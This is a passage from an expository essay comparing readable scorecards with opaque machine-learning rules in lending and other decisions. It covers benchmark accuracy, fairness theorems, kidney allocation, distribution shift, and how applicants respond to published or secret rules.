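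It is hard to know whether such a simple rule exists. If the simple rules were a random sample of the complex ones, the answer would depend on how many there were of each and how many of the complex rules were near-best. With 100,000 complex rules, 1% of them near-best, a random sample of 526 would be enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% were near-best, the sample would need 5,156 rules. But scorecards are not chosen at random, and the paper calls this example artificial.

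A more realistic theorem replaces the lottery with two assumptions. The simple class must approximate the complex one, so that every near-best complex rule has a simple rule within a small distance δ. The measure of error must also be smooth, so that rules with similar outputs have similar errors. Each rule can be treated as a point in space. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple rule, so there are at least as many good simple rules as balls.

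Either assumption can fail. If the simple rules are concentrated in one part of the complex class, the Rashomon set may lie elsewhere. If the error isn't smooth, a simple rule can be very close to a good one and still be bad. Error measured by counting mistakes is not smooth, because a tiny change in score can move an applicant across the threshold. Most of the results about noise use this measure, so they do not combine with this theorem into one complete proof.

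Semenova, Rudin and Parr admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify, but they suggest an indirect test. If several very different methods reach about the same accuracy on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable rule is more likely to succeed. The lender could try this in an afternoon before starting the slow search for a good scorecard.

Rudin expects the argument to fail for images and language. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there is almost no noise to blur the differences between rules, and the Rashomon effect may be much weaker. The approximation assumption also looks doubtful, since no short scorecard based on individual pixels comes close to what a neural network computes. Breiman's figures fit this pattern, as his forest helped greatly with letters, whose identity is seldom in doubt, but hardly at all with diabetes.

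### When only some applicants can be accepted

Suppose the lender in the four-cell example has 400 applicants and money for 100 loans. If it knows only x, it can do no better than draw lots among the 200 people with x = 1, and on average 65 of the 100 borrowers will repay. If it also knows z, it can lend to the 100 people with x = 1 and z = 1, and 70 will repay. A simple rule that ignores z therefore loses nothing in yes-or-no predictions, but it loses five repayments per 100 loans when the lender has to rank applicants.

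Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that a large family of simple rules has this weakness, and that it affects fairness as well as performance. In their model, an organisation ranks applicants and admits some fraction from the top. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and has a list of features, which alone determine how well the applicant will do. The better a combination of features, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it.

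A rule counts as simple if it sorts people into cells, each defined by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. At least one cell must mix people who would perform differently. This definition covers short decision trees and any rule that drops some of the variables. Efficiency is the average performance of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The theorem is that every simple rule has an alternative that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable whatever fraction is admitted, and both more efficient and more equitable for some fractions.

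The four cells can illustrate this once the applicants are divided into groups:

| Cell | Chance of repayment | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, z = 1 | 0.70 | 80 | 20 |
| x = 1, z = 0 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 |
| x = 0, z = 1 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 |
| x = 0, z = 0 | 0.30 | 20 | 80 |

The lender could fill its 100 places in three ways:

| Method | Expected to repay | Expected from the disadvantaged group |
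|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among everyone with x = 1 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| Accept everyone with x = 1 and z = 1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Accept the 20 disadvantaged people with x = 1 and z = 1, then draw lots among the others with x = 1 | 65.6 | 37.8 |

Using both facts in the obvious way raises repayment but accepts fewer disadvantaged applicants than the simple rule does. The last method beats the simple rule on both counts, because it picks out strong disadvantaged applicants whom the simple rule had averaged with weaker ones. The first result therefore doesn't show that simple rules are fairer.

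The proof works the same way. If a cell contains both groups, one can move its best disadvantaged members up the ranking or its worst advantaged members down. The hard case is a rule in which every cell that combines applicants of different quality contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must somewhere score an advantaged applicant above a disadvantaged one with identical features, and correcting this gives the improvement. Sometimes the only improvement treats identical applicants differently, such as by lottery.

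In a second theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that simple rules can create an incentive to discriminate. Whenever a rule ignores group membership and averages together people who would perform differently, adding group information raises efficiency and lowers equity. In the example, a lender that knows both x and z gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it knows only x, group membership becomes a proxy for z. Among applicants with x = 1, 65.7% of advantaged applicants repay, but only 63.3% of disadvantaged ones do, because fewer of them have z = 1.

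The effect can be large. Suppose applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three features, and each feature is present in 90% of advantaged people and 10% of disadvantaged people. If the two groups are the same size and an organisation can check only one thing about each applicant, it does best to check the group. If it admits the advantaged group, 97.2% of those admitted are qualified, compared with 91.0% if it admits everyone who has one particular feature. As evidence from outside the model, Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on policies that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect, perhaps because employers were guessing at what they could no longer ask.

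These theorems apply to fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. The disadvantage has to hold at every level of performance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where the advantaged group is ahead only on average, 0.182 against 0.174, and a simple rule cannot be improved. They also leave open whether the first theorem extends to linear rules, so it does not directly cover scorecards that add up points. The improved rule may have to favour people because of their group, which would be illegal for a US lender if the groups were races. The theorem also does not establish how large the improvement is, and in the loan example repayment rises by only 0.6 points.

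Kleinberg and Mullainathan also acknowledge that readable rules are easier to audit for bias, a benefit their definition of equity leaves out. Their model assumes that the organisation can calculate every cell's true average, which is the model's most important limitation for the dispute with Breiman. A real lender has to estimate those averages from past loans, and with many small cells its estimates may be worse than a crude average over one large cell.

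### Weights that nobody fitted

The psychologist Robyn Dawes took an extreme approach to this estimation problem in a 1979 article on "improper" linear models, which use simple weights instead of fitting each one to data. The simplest version weights every input equally. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can predict better than fitted ones when the fitting errors are larger than the real differences in the inputs' importance.

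For example, if two uncorrelated inputs with the same spread have true weights of 0.55 and 0.45, giving each a weight of 0.50 adds 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 to the average squared error. If the lender has a small sample and can estimate each weight only to within about 0.10, fitting adds about 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, four times as much. The lender would need four times as many cases for fitting to do as well as equal weights. This helps explain why a card with crude whole-number points can predict about as well as one with precise decimals. But someone still has to choose the right inputs and know whether each should count for or against an applicant.

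Lin and colleagues add an argument about change. Suppose a lender trains a rule in one town and uses it in another. In both towns the chance of repayment is the sum of the same linear part and a nonlinear part, which may differ. Call the nonlinear part g in the old town and h in the new one. A flexible rule learns the linear part and g, whereas a linear rule learns only the linear part. In the new town, the flexible rule's avoidable squared error is the average of (h − g)², and the linear rule's is the average of h². The linear rule therefore does better if

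average of g × h < ½ × average of g².

The linear rule is more accurate if less than half of the old pattern carries over. Suppose people with short account histories and high debts repay 10 points more often in the old town than the two facts separately would suggest, because many of them are medical students. If the difference is only 3 points in the new town, the flexible rule overstates their chances of repaying by 7 points and the linear rule understates them by 3. If it is 8 points, the flexible rule is off by 2 and the linear rule by 8. When the flexible rule also has the larger estimation error, as it often does with limited data, the linear rule can be more accurate even if somewhat more than half of the pattern carries over.

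The result assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same and that only the nonlinear part changes. If missed payments become less informative, the linear rule also becomes less accurate. If the nonlinear pattern is the same everywhere, leaving it out makes predictions worse. Lin and colleagues recommend testing rules on a whole town or year left out of training, because a random sample of old cases contains the same local patterns as the rest.

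This argument supports linear rules rather than readable ones, since it applies equally to a linear formula with a thousand inputs. An additive model that is readable but not linear could still apply a pattern from one town to another where it doesn't hold. But because the model is readable, a loan officer who knows the new town might recognise the medical students' bonus on a plot and remove it.

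### Choosing among equally good rules

The existence of many good rules is also a problem for the people they judge, whose outcomes can depend on which rule is chosen. The three near-best rules in the four-cell example agree about applicants who have both x and z, or neither, but disagree about the other half of applicants. The lender may not know which rule is most accurate, so it may be unable to justify its choice on that ground. If it has 100 past cases, 25 in each cell, there is about a 15% chance that "x and z" will look more accurate than "x".

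Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, review 80 papers on this problem. They divide developers' choices into those made for a reason, those made out of habit, and arbitrary ones such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Someone may be refused a loan because of the seed. The explanation for a refusal can also differ between equally accurate models, with one pointing to a missed payment and another to the age of the account. Breiman had similarly criticised statisticians for drawing conclusions from a single well-fitting model. He found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same error.

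Complex rules have this problem too, so it is not a reason to prefer them. Choosing the most readable of several equally accurate rules at least has a stated reason. But many short cards may do equally well, and Breiman warned that cutting a model from 15 variables to 4 makes the selection especially unstable. His remedy was to average many competing models. In a study of toxic chemicals that he cites, an average of many four-variable models was more accurate and more stable than a single one, but a reader would have lost the short formula.

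Some arbitrariness may even be useful. Ganesh and colleagues note that if many organisations rely on the same model, they can all turn away the same people, and that deliberate randomness could prevent this. A more modest remedy for a single lender is to disclose the arbitrariness. Rudin reports that software can now list every near-best small decision tree for a dataset, which was not practical on a computer in 1984. A lender using one of these trees could tell Anna how many of its equally good alternatives would have approved her.

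## Measured accuracy of inspectable and opaque rules

Researchers measure how much accuracy is lost with a readable design by training readable and opaque rules on the same past cases, then testing both on cases not used in training. The most widely cited comparisons date from around 2018 and found almost no loss. Larger tests since then have usually found a loss, and it has grown as opaque methods have improved.

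### Recidivism and credit in 2018

Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of any new arrests within two years. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later used these records to compare COMPAS with a logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions. The regression predicted correctly for 66.8% of defendants and COMPAS for 65.4%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%.

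Rudin and her colleagues fitted a short list of rules to the same records. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no further arrest. It was right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as COMPAS.

COMPAS may be a weak comparison, because outsiders don't know how well its designers fitted it to places like Broward County. But Dressel and Farid also trained a more flexible and much less readable method on seven facts, and it was only 65.2% accurate. These records seem to contain no further pattern that a more complex method could use.

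The second comparison came from Fair Isaac, now called FICO, where Hoadley had built his scorecards. In 2018 the company gave researchers the records of about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes and asked them to train an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team found that it did not need an opaque model and submitted an additive one, which combines related facts into subscores and adds them up. The model classified about 74% of applicants correctly, and the accuracy of the team's best opaque models differed by less than one percentage point.

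Rearrest and default both depend heavily on chance, so they are the kind of outcome for which Semenova and colleagues would expect a simple rule to do well. Two datasets are also weak evidence of how often inspectable and opaque rules are equally accurate, and the opaque methods of 2018 are no longer the best available.

### How TabArena keeps score

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) designed *TabArena* as a benchmark that researchers could keep up to date. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they reviewed from earlier studies. They excluded duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and anything with fewer than 500 training rows. They also excluded datasets where a random split into training and test rows would be unrealistic, for example because conditions change over time. The remaining tables, which include FICO's credit data, have between 748 and 150,000 rows. In 38 of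 them the task is to predict a category, such as repayment or default, and in the other 13 a number.

TabArena ranks methods with Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of methods, and the method with the lower error wins. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. The gap between two ratings gives the share of datasets on which the higher-rated method should win:

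expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400)).

A gap of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, or 91%.

Elo ignores the margin of victory. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report improvability, which is how much lower the best method's error is:

improvability = (method's error − best method's error) ÷ method's error.

For yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark defines error as 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a rule gives a higher score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to one who defaulted. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a rule has an AUC of 0.90 and the best method on that dataset has 0.93, their errors are 0.10 and 0.07, and the rule's improvability is (0.10 − 0.07) ÷ 0.10 = 30%. The benchmark averages improvability over all the datasets, and lower is better.

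### Linear models, additive models and foundation models

Two methods on the leaderboard are readable in the senses that matter here. One is an ordinary linear or logistic model, and the other is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds each of its curves from many tiny trees.

Tabular foundation models are at the opaque extreme. Their developers train a large neural network on many tables, often artificial ones, until it can predict the missing entries of a table it has never seen. A lender would give the network its past loans together with Anna's application and get a prediction without training anything. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model and prints the full TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026, when it had 99 entries, up from 44 in June 2025.

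| Method | Elo, June 2025 | Improvability, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 21.0% | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, an ensemble of trees | 1,532 | 8.3% | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFNv2, a foundation model | 1,414 | 8.3% | 1,326 | 18.7% |
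| LimiX-2, a foundation model | – | – | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | – | – | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The random forest and the last two models ran on default settings. The testers tuned each of the other methods and averaged several versions of it. TabPFNv2 could not handle the larger datasets in 2025, so its scores on those are the default random forest's.

Kumo-Tabular's rating is 703 points higher than the EBM's, which implies that it should win on about 98% of datasets, or 50 out of 51. The ratings would be the same if it won by only a tiny margin each time. They can also mislead because they depend on which other methods are included. The linear model's rating rose by 69 points between the two leaderboards for this reason, even though it fell further behind the best methods.

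Improvability shows the size of the gap better, and on this measure the gap has widened. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on the lender's data, the best method would reach about 0.83 at the June 2025 average and about 0.84 at the October 2026 average. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.95, the best method would reach 0.957 and 0.960 respectively. One extra point of AUC might make good money for a lender with millions of loans, but a clinic with 200 patients might not be able to detect the improvement.

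Some of the widening may be an artefact. With 99 entries instead of 44, chance alone makes the best result on each dataset better. Developers have also had more than a year to compare their designs on the same 51 public datasets. But luck cannot explain most of the widening, because Kumo-Tabular alone comes within 4.4% of the best result on average. In June 2025 the leading method, a neural network called RealMLP, was 6.4% behind the best result, even though its competitors were weaker.

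The averages also cover very different tasks. For predicting a number, the linear model's improvability is 38.7% and the EBM's is 16.4%. For predicting a category, as in lending, the EBM's is 22.1%. That last figure is an average over 38 tables, and several of them could still be ties like the ones from 2018.

The leaderboard score is too favorable to the EBM as a readable design because it comes from averaging many models, while a loan officer would want to read one set of curves. The benchmark trains each EBM eight times on overlapping parts of the data and averages the eight, then averages again over different settings. Neither leaderboard includes a scorecard, which would probably do worse than an EBM because it represents each input's effect in less detail.

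### Which readable methods do best

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no answer. The EBM ranked first at predicting numbers, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and two other flexible methods. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. A direct comparison of scores found no significant difference between the EBM and symbolic regression, so a one-line formula can sometimes compete with the many curves of an EBM.

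On yes-or-no tasks, the EBM was slightly ahead, a crude method called naive Bayes did badly, and the rest were too close to rank. The study also tried to use a dataset's features, such as its size or the overlap between classes, to predict which method would perform best. This worked fairly well for tasks that predict a number but failed for yes-or-no tasks. A lender therefore has no reliable way to choose among a small tree, a logistic regression and an additive model without trying them all.

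The study is relevant to Rudin's complaint that Breiman judged simple models by the mediocre trees of 1984. It compared ordinary decision trees with a modern method that searches for the best small tree overall. The modern method's trees were much smaller but no more accurate, if anything slightly less so, and took about a hundred times as long to find. On this evidence, a better search makes trees easier to read without much loss of accuracy, but does not make them as accurate as ensembles.

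The study includes no opaque method, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. It does suggest that the loss depends heavily on which readable method an organisation picks. Comparing an ensemble with a plain linear model will often exaggerate the accuracy lost to readability, as the TabArena figures also show.

### Shrinking a formula to a tally

An EBM's curves are still much more complex than a card that a clerk can add up. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) measures how accuracy changes as a formula is simplified into such a card. It starts with a model that multiplies all the inputs together, each raised to a fitted power, and turns the result into a probability. For one set of loans, the formula was fully visible but had 42 inputs, too many for anyone to want to read.

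They then simplified it in several ways. Pruning keeps only the inputs with the largest powers. The directional version also keeps only the sign of each remaining power, so every input counts equally. The scorecard replaces each input with a yes-or-no condition, such as "high card balance", and turns the powers into points. In their example, the powers for card balance, time in employment and age are 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4. The largest gets 5 points, the second gets 5 × 0.9 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3, and the third gets 5 × 0.4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1. The tally gives every condition one point.

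They scored each version by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged customers who really are defaulters or fraudsters, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Flagging customers at random would give a score equal to the share of defaulters or fraudsters in the data.

| Task | Random flagging | Full formula | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
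|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely reduces accuracy, even when it cuts 42 inputs to seven. Most of the loss comes from replacing amounts with yes-or-no conditions. In the loan formula, the two strongest inputs are the interest a borrower has paid, with a power of 1.92, and the borrower's total payments, with a power of −1.77, so the score depends largely on how the two compare. Suppose one borrower has paid $2,000 of interest out of $4,000 in total, and another $2,000 out of $12,000. The formula gives them very different scores. But if the typical total is $15,000, both have "low total payments" and get the same score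 from the scorecard.

These figures overstate how much accuracy a good scorecard would lose. Lumadjeng and colleagues split every input at its median to isolate the effect of yes-or-no conditions. Someone designing a real scorecard would search for better cut-off points and might divide an input into several bands. The card fraud data is also a poor test, because its inputs are anonymous mathematical mixtures for which "high" and "low" have no ordinary meaning. The study also didn't include an opaque model for comparison.

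The formula's strongest inputs for the loan data are also records of payments, which borrowers make only after they get the loan, so a lender deciding on Anna's application would not have them. A score of 0.886 measures how well one can recognise a loan that is already going wrong. Credit card default is probably closer to the lender's problem, and there the full formula scores 0.380 and the tally 0.334. The tally beats the scorecard, which fits Dawes's finding that equal weights can do better than fitted ones.

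On the same data, the directional version is as accurate as the full formula but ranks people differently. Lumadjeng and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.744 between the two rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The versions therefore disagree about the order of roughly one pair of customers in eight, so simplifying a rule can change who gets refused without reducing its accuracy.

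They also surveyed 36 people, using the loan and account fraud rules. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, even for the pruned formula, but people rated all three simpler versions as easier to understand. The 14 respondents who worked in finance or risk preferred the directional version in 57% of their choices and the point-based ones in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the point-based versions 72% of the time and the directional one 18%. (The analysis left out two people with neither background.)

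None of them knew how accurate the rules were, and the rule they said they would prefer may not be the one they would use well at work. The directional version is also less usable than it looks, because a sentence such as "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low" does not specify what counts as high or what to do when the conditions conflict. A loan officer could not decide a case with it by hand, whereas the scorecard and the tally give complete instructions.

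### Where the cost falls in kidney allocation

A readable rule can do as well as an opaque one on most cases but much worse on a few, and an average can hide this difference. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) looked for those few cases in the allocation of donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recover from dead donors never reach a patient. Staff must offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they search. If they expect the search to fail, they can leave the order and place the kidney quickly, which is unfair to the patients they skip.

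The researchers trained several models to predict whether anyone would accept a kidney within its first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for following the queue with a hard-to-place kidney and 0.5 for skipping the queue needlessly. If p is the chance of acceptance within those 100 offers, the average penalty is 1 − p for following the queue and 0.5p for skipping it. These are equal when p is 2/3, so staff should follow the queue when p is higher and skip it when p is lower.

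The two readable models were a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules that software had picked out of a random forest. Each rule came with a 99% confidence interval for p, and it certified an action if the whole interval lay on one side of 2/3. For example, one branch of the tree had an interval from 0.499 to 0.663, just below 2/3, so it certified leaving the order. Another branch's interval ran from 0.486 to 0.710, which included 2/3, so the tree abstained.

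When both models certified the same action, or one certified an action and the other abstained, the system took that action. When both abstained or they disagreed, it passed the kidney to XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of trees, which stood in for a human expert. The researchers compared this arrangement with using XGBoost for everything, on 21,574 kidneys that they had kept out of training:

| What the readable models did | Share of kidneys | Average cost with readable rules | Average cost with XGBoost |
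|---|---|---|---|
| Both certified the same action | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree certified one | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set certified one | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Both abstained, or they disagreed | 6.5% | – | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Overall accuracy was 80.2% with the readable rules and 81.5% with XGBoost, and the average cost was 9.1% higher with the readable rules. The kidneys that only one readable model could certify made up 14.2% of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the added cost. They were hard for XGBoost too, which classified only about 65% of them correctly. Most were of middling quality; both readable models could usually certify kidneys that were clearly good or clearly bad.

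If the system also referred every kidney that only one model had certified to an expert or an opaque model, it would avoid about two-thirds of the added cost. The share of kidneys referred would rise from 6.5% to about a fifth, and readable rules would decide the rest. Pollack and colleagues accept the higher cost because they want as many decisions as possible to come with a rule that a doctor can check.

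The test data included 2,738 relatively healthy kidneys that nobody used. The readable system would have flagged 1,920 of them for quick placement, and XGBoost would have flagged 2,079. That difference of 159 kidneys matters for patients, though flagging a kidney does not guarantee that a patient would have received it.

In all these scores, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what doctors did in the past, and doctors may have been wrong. Because the rules were readable, the researchers could ask an AI agent based on GPT-6 to check them against the medical literature. It reviewed all 113 rules that certified an action and recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to a doctor for review and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Doctors have often turned down these donors' kidneys, but recent studies suggest that many of them work well after a transplant.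 A more accurate model may just have learned this habit better. The agent chose which literature to use, and doctors have not yet confirmed its advice, so the audit shows only that such a check is feasible.

### When conditions change

Benchmarks with random splits may favour opaque rules, because the test cases resemble the training cases more closely than future cases will. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models outperform complex ones in medicine, finance and policy because future cases differ from past ones. Hospitals change their procedures and economies go through cycles, so old records lose their value before anyone can collect enough for a complex model. The model then uses its extra capacity to learn patterns that will not last. Complex models can keep improving with more data in fields such as physics or board games, where the rules stay the same.

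To predict whether a simple or complex model will perform better, Lukas scores each field on five questions, such as whether its patterns are stable and how much data there is for the model's complexity. The resulting index agreed with the published evidence in 13 of 15 fields. This support is weaker than it seems because Lukas included only fields where researchers had already compared simple and complex models under changing conditions. Researchers may be more likely to make that comparison where they suspect that complex models fail. Lukas acknowledges that this leaves out fields such as language, where complex models clearly perform better.

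Five of the thirteen successes also come from stable fields such as physics, games and vision, where few people would have expected a simple model to do well. In the changing fields, the index was right in eight cases out of ten, a result that coin flips would match or beat about one time in 18.

A bigger difficulty is that, in changing fields, Lukas gives the win to the model whose score falls less, even if it is still the worse model afterwards. In one of his examples, predicting deaths in intensive care, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 on the training period to 0.760 later on, while a simple logistic regression's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas counts this as a win for the regression, but the network's lowest AUC in any period was 0.740, still higher than the regression's best. A hospital that wanted accurate predictions should have chosen the network, though it should not have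 expected the AUC to stay at 0.954.

His lending example shows the same pattern of decline. On loans from later years, a neural network's AUC fell by 0.039 and a tree ensemble's fell by 0.020, while that of a logistic regression on eight facts rose by 0.020. Such stability has some value of its own, since a lender can set interest rates with more confidence if it expects its model to perform consistently. The result also fits Lin and colleagues' argument that linear rules can hold up better in new conditions.

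BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, gives a broader test with 142 datasets, some of which use more realistic splits. In a time-ordered split, the test cases come after the training cases. In a grouped split, they come from groups, such as hospitals or customers, that do not appear in the training data. Cheng and colleagues report an improvability of 29.0% for the linear model, compared with 17.4% for LightGBM and 7.8% for Kumo-Tabular. The linear model would probably do much better if simple models usually won when conditions change. But the totals also include datasets with random splits, which could hide some advantage, and the benchmark has no results for EBMs.

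The linear model does seem to do very well occasionally. Its average rank on the leaderboard is 31st out of 41, about the same as the default random forest's 32nd, but the harmonic mean of its ranks is better, at 18.5 compared with 25.5. The harmonic mean rewards occasional high places. A method that came first once and 41st once would have an ordinary average of 21 and a harmonic mean of about 2. So a lender has good reason to include a linear model when it tests rules on its most recent loans, even though the linear model will usually lose.

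*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also changed the conditions between training and testing. For numerical tasks, the researchers removed a quarter of the range from the training data, such as the highest values, and tested on that quarter. Decision trees and a method with many polynomial terms dropped in the ranking, while a linear model that discards weak inputs held up comparatively well, as Lukas would predict. The simplest model still did not rank first, and the EBM, one of the more flexible readable methods, remained among the best.

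### Readable rules from foundation models

The models at the top of TabArena are harder to read than the lender's 400 trees, which someone could print out. A foundation model has no separate rule for lending, because it computes each prediction from the applicant's details and the whole table of past loans. TabAbax, which ranked 11th out of 99, does this with about 29 million learned numbers.

In *GAMformer* (2024), Andreas Mueller, Julien Siems and colleagues trained such a network on artificial tables to produce the curves of an additive model. The lender would give the network its past loans and get back one curve for age, another for debt and so on. From then on the lender would use only the curves, which a loan officer could read like those of an EBM. In tests, GAMformer's curves were about as accurate as those from other leading methods.

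The officer still cannot see how the network arrived at the curves. If the curve for debt has an odd bump at 35%, the officer can see and remove it, but cannot find out whether it came from the lender's borrowers or from something the network learned from artificial tables. In Lipton's terms, the rule is decomposable but lacks algorithmic transparency. Because it is additive, it also cannot use the complicated interactions that may explain part of the foundation models' lead.

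The lender could instead generate 100,000 fictional applicants, score them with a foundation model, and fit a scorecard to those scores. This could help a lender with few past loans, because the scorecard would be fitted to far more examples. But if the effect of debt depends on the applicant's job, a scorecard with no line for that combination cannot capture it, however many examples are used. The scorecard may also reproduce the model's mistakes.

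A third option is to keep the scorecard and let the network adjust its total, so Anna's 3 points might become 3.6 or 4.2. This could recover much of the lost accuracy, but the network would then decide all the close cases, including Anna's. The kidney system avoids this by using its opaque model only for the 6.5% of cases that the readable rules cannot settle, though those are also cases where a doctor would most want a reason.

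The networks may be less mysterious than their size suggests. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that foundation models with quite different designs reach similar accuracy and make their final predictions simply, by finding similar rows in the table. A lender might then be able to show Anna the past borrowers who counted most in her case. However, the network measures similarity using internal numbers it computes from each row, so she could see that it had compared her with a particular borrower who defaulted, but not what they had in common.

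## What happens when people can see the rule that judges them

With a readable scorecard, Anna can see what to change before she applies again. She might pay every bill on time for a year, which would probably make her a safer borrower. She might also move a debt into her husband's name, which would improve her score without making her a safer borrower. The second response is gaming, and organisations often say they keep rules secret to prevent it. Researchers have studied how much secrecy helps, mostly with game-theoretic models and occasionally with field trials.

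### A published threshold

Computer scientists call the usual model strategic classification. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game with two moves. First the designer publishes a rule. Then each applicant looks for the least burdensome change that would win approval, and makes it if the gain outweighs the burden. The designer knows how burdensome each change is and chooses the rule that will make the fewest errors after everyone has responded.

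Suppose the lender has a longer scorecard, on which unqualified applicants score 8 and qualified ones 10.5. Gaining a point costs an applicant $100, and a loan is worth $300 to them. If nobody changed their score, a threshold of 10 would separate the two groups perfectly. But once the lender publishes the threshold, the unqualified applicants each spend $200 to gain two points, and the lender approves everyone.

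An unqualified applicant will pay up to 3 and can therefore reach 11. If the lender sets the threshold just above 11, it keeps these applicants out and makes no errors. But the qualified applicants bear the whole cost, because each must pay a little over 0.5 for a loan they deserved from the start.

This remedy works because gaining a point takes the same effort for everyone. Suppose some unqualified applicants have a knowledgeable friend and can gain each point with only 0.5 units of effort. They can raise their scores by six points, to 14, while qualified applicants who must make the full effort will not go above 13.5. Any threshold that keeps out these unqualified applicants would then also keep out the qualified ones.

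### Two prices

The lender might prefer to keep the threshold at 10 and tell nobody. If applicants then left their scores alone, every decision would be right and no one would pay anything. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what a designer loses by giving up this situation:

price of transparency = designer's error when the rule is public and people respond to it ÷ designer's error when people report honestly.

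If the error is 5 with a public rule and 4 with honest reports, the price, which is the ratio of the two, is 1.25. One example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school were known to count books, applicants would soon have, or claim to have, many more of them, and the count would predict success less well.

The ratio cannot fall below 1, because honest reports are the best information the designer could have. It also leaves out what applicants spend. More importantly, Akyol and colleagues assume that people report honestly whenever the rule is hidden. Ghalme and colleagues think this is unrealistic. They point to the abundant online advice on improving credit scores, and to a project that collected records from the German public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score. Kerckhoffs likewise expected secret designs to fall into enemy hands.

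On their account, people who cannot see a rule guess it from other people's results and respond to the guess. They define

price of opacity = designer's error when people respond to their guess − designer's error when they respond to the published rule.

A positive price means that secrecy makes the decisions worse. Suppose the lender uses the threshold just above 11 but hides it, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is about 10.8. Qualified applicants pay 0.3 to reach 10.8, unqualified applicants pay 2.8, and the lender refuses them all. A small error in locating the threshold can affect almost everyone, because people who alter their scores aim for where they think it is. Here the error was only about 0.2, and nobody's original score lay between 10.8 and 11.

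Ghalme and colleagues prove that when secrecy changes someone's result, it is always from acceptance under the published rule to rejection under the hidden one. Some of these people deserve rejection, so secrecy corrects some errors by accident. But it can't correct more errors than the published rule would have made. If that rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for more than 10%, the new errors must outnumber the corrections.

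The price of opacity can also be negative, because secrecy can make a badly chosen rule work better. If the lender hides its original threshold of 10 and unqualified applicants guess 9.5, they pay 1.5 to reach it and still fail, while qualified applicants pass with the 10.5 they already had. But in experiments with a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity could be quite large. Secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, in which unequal access to such results leads to unfair decisions between groups.

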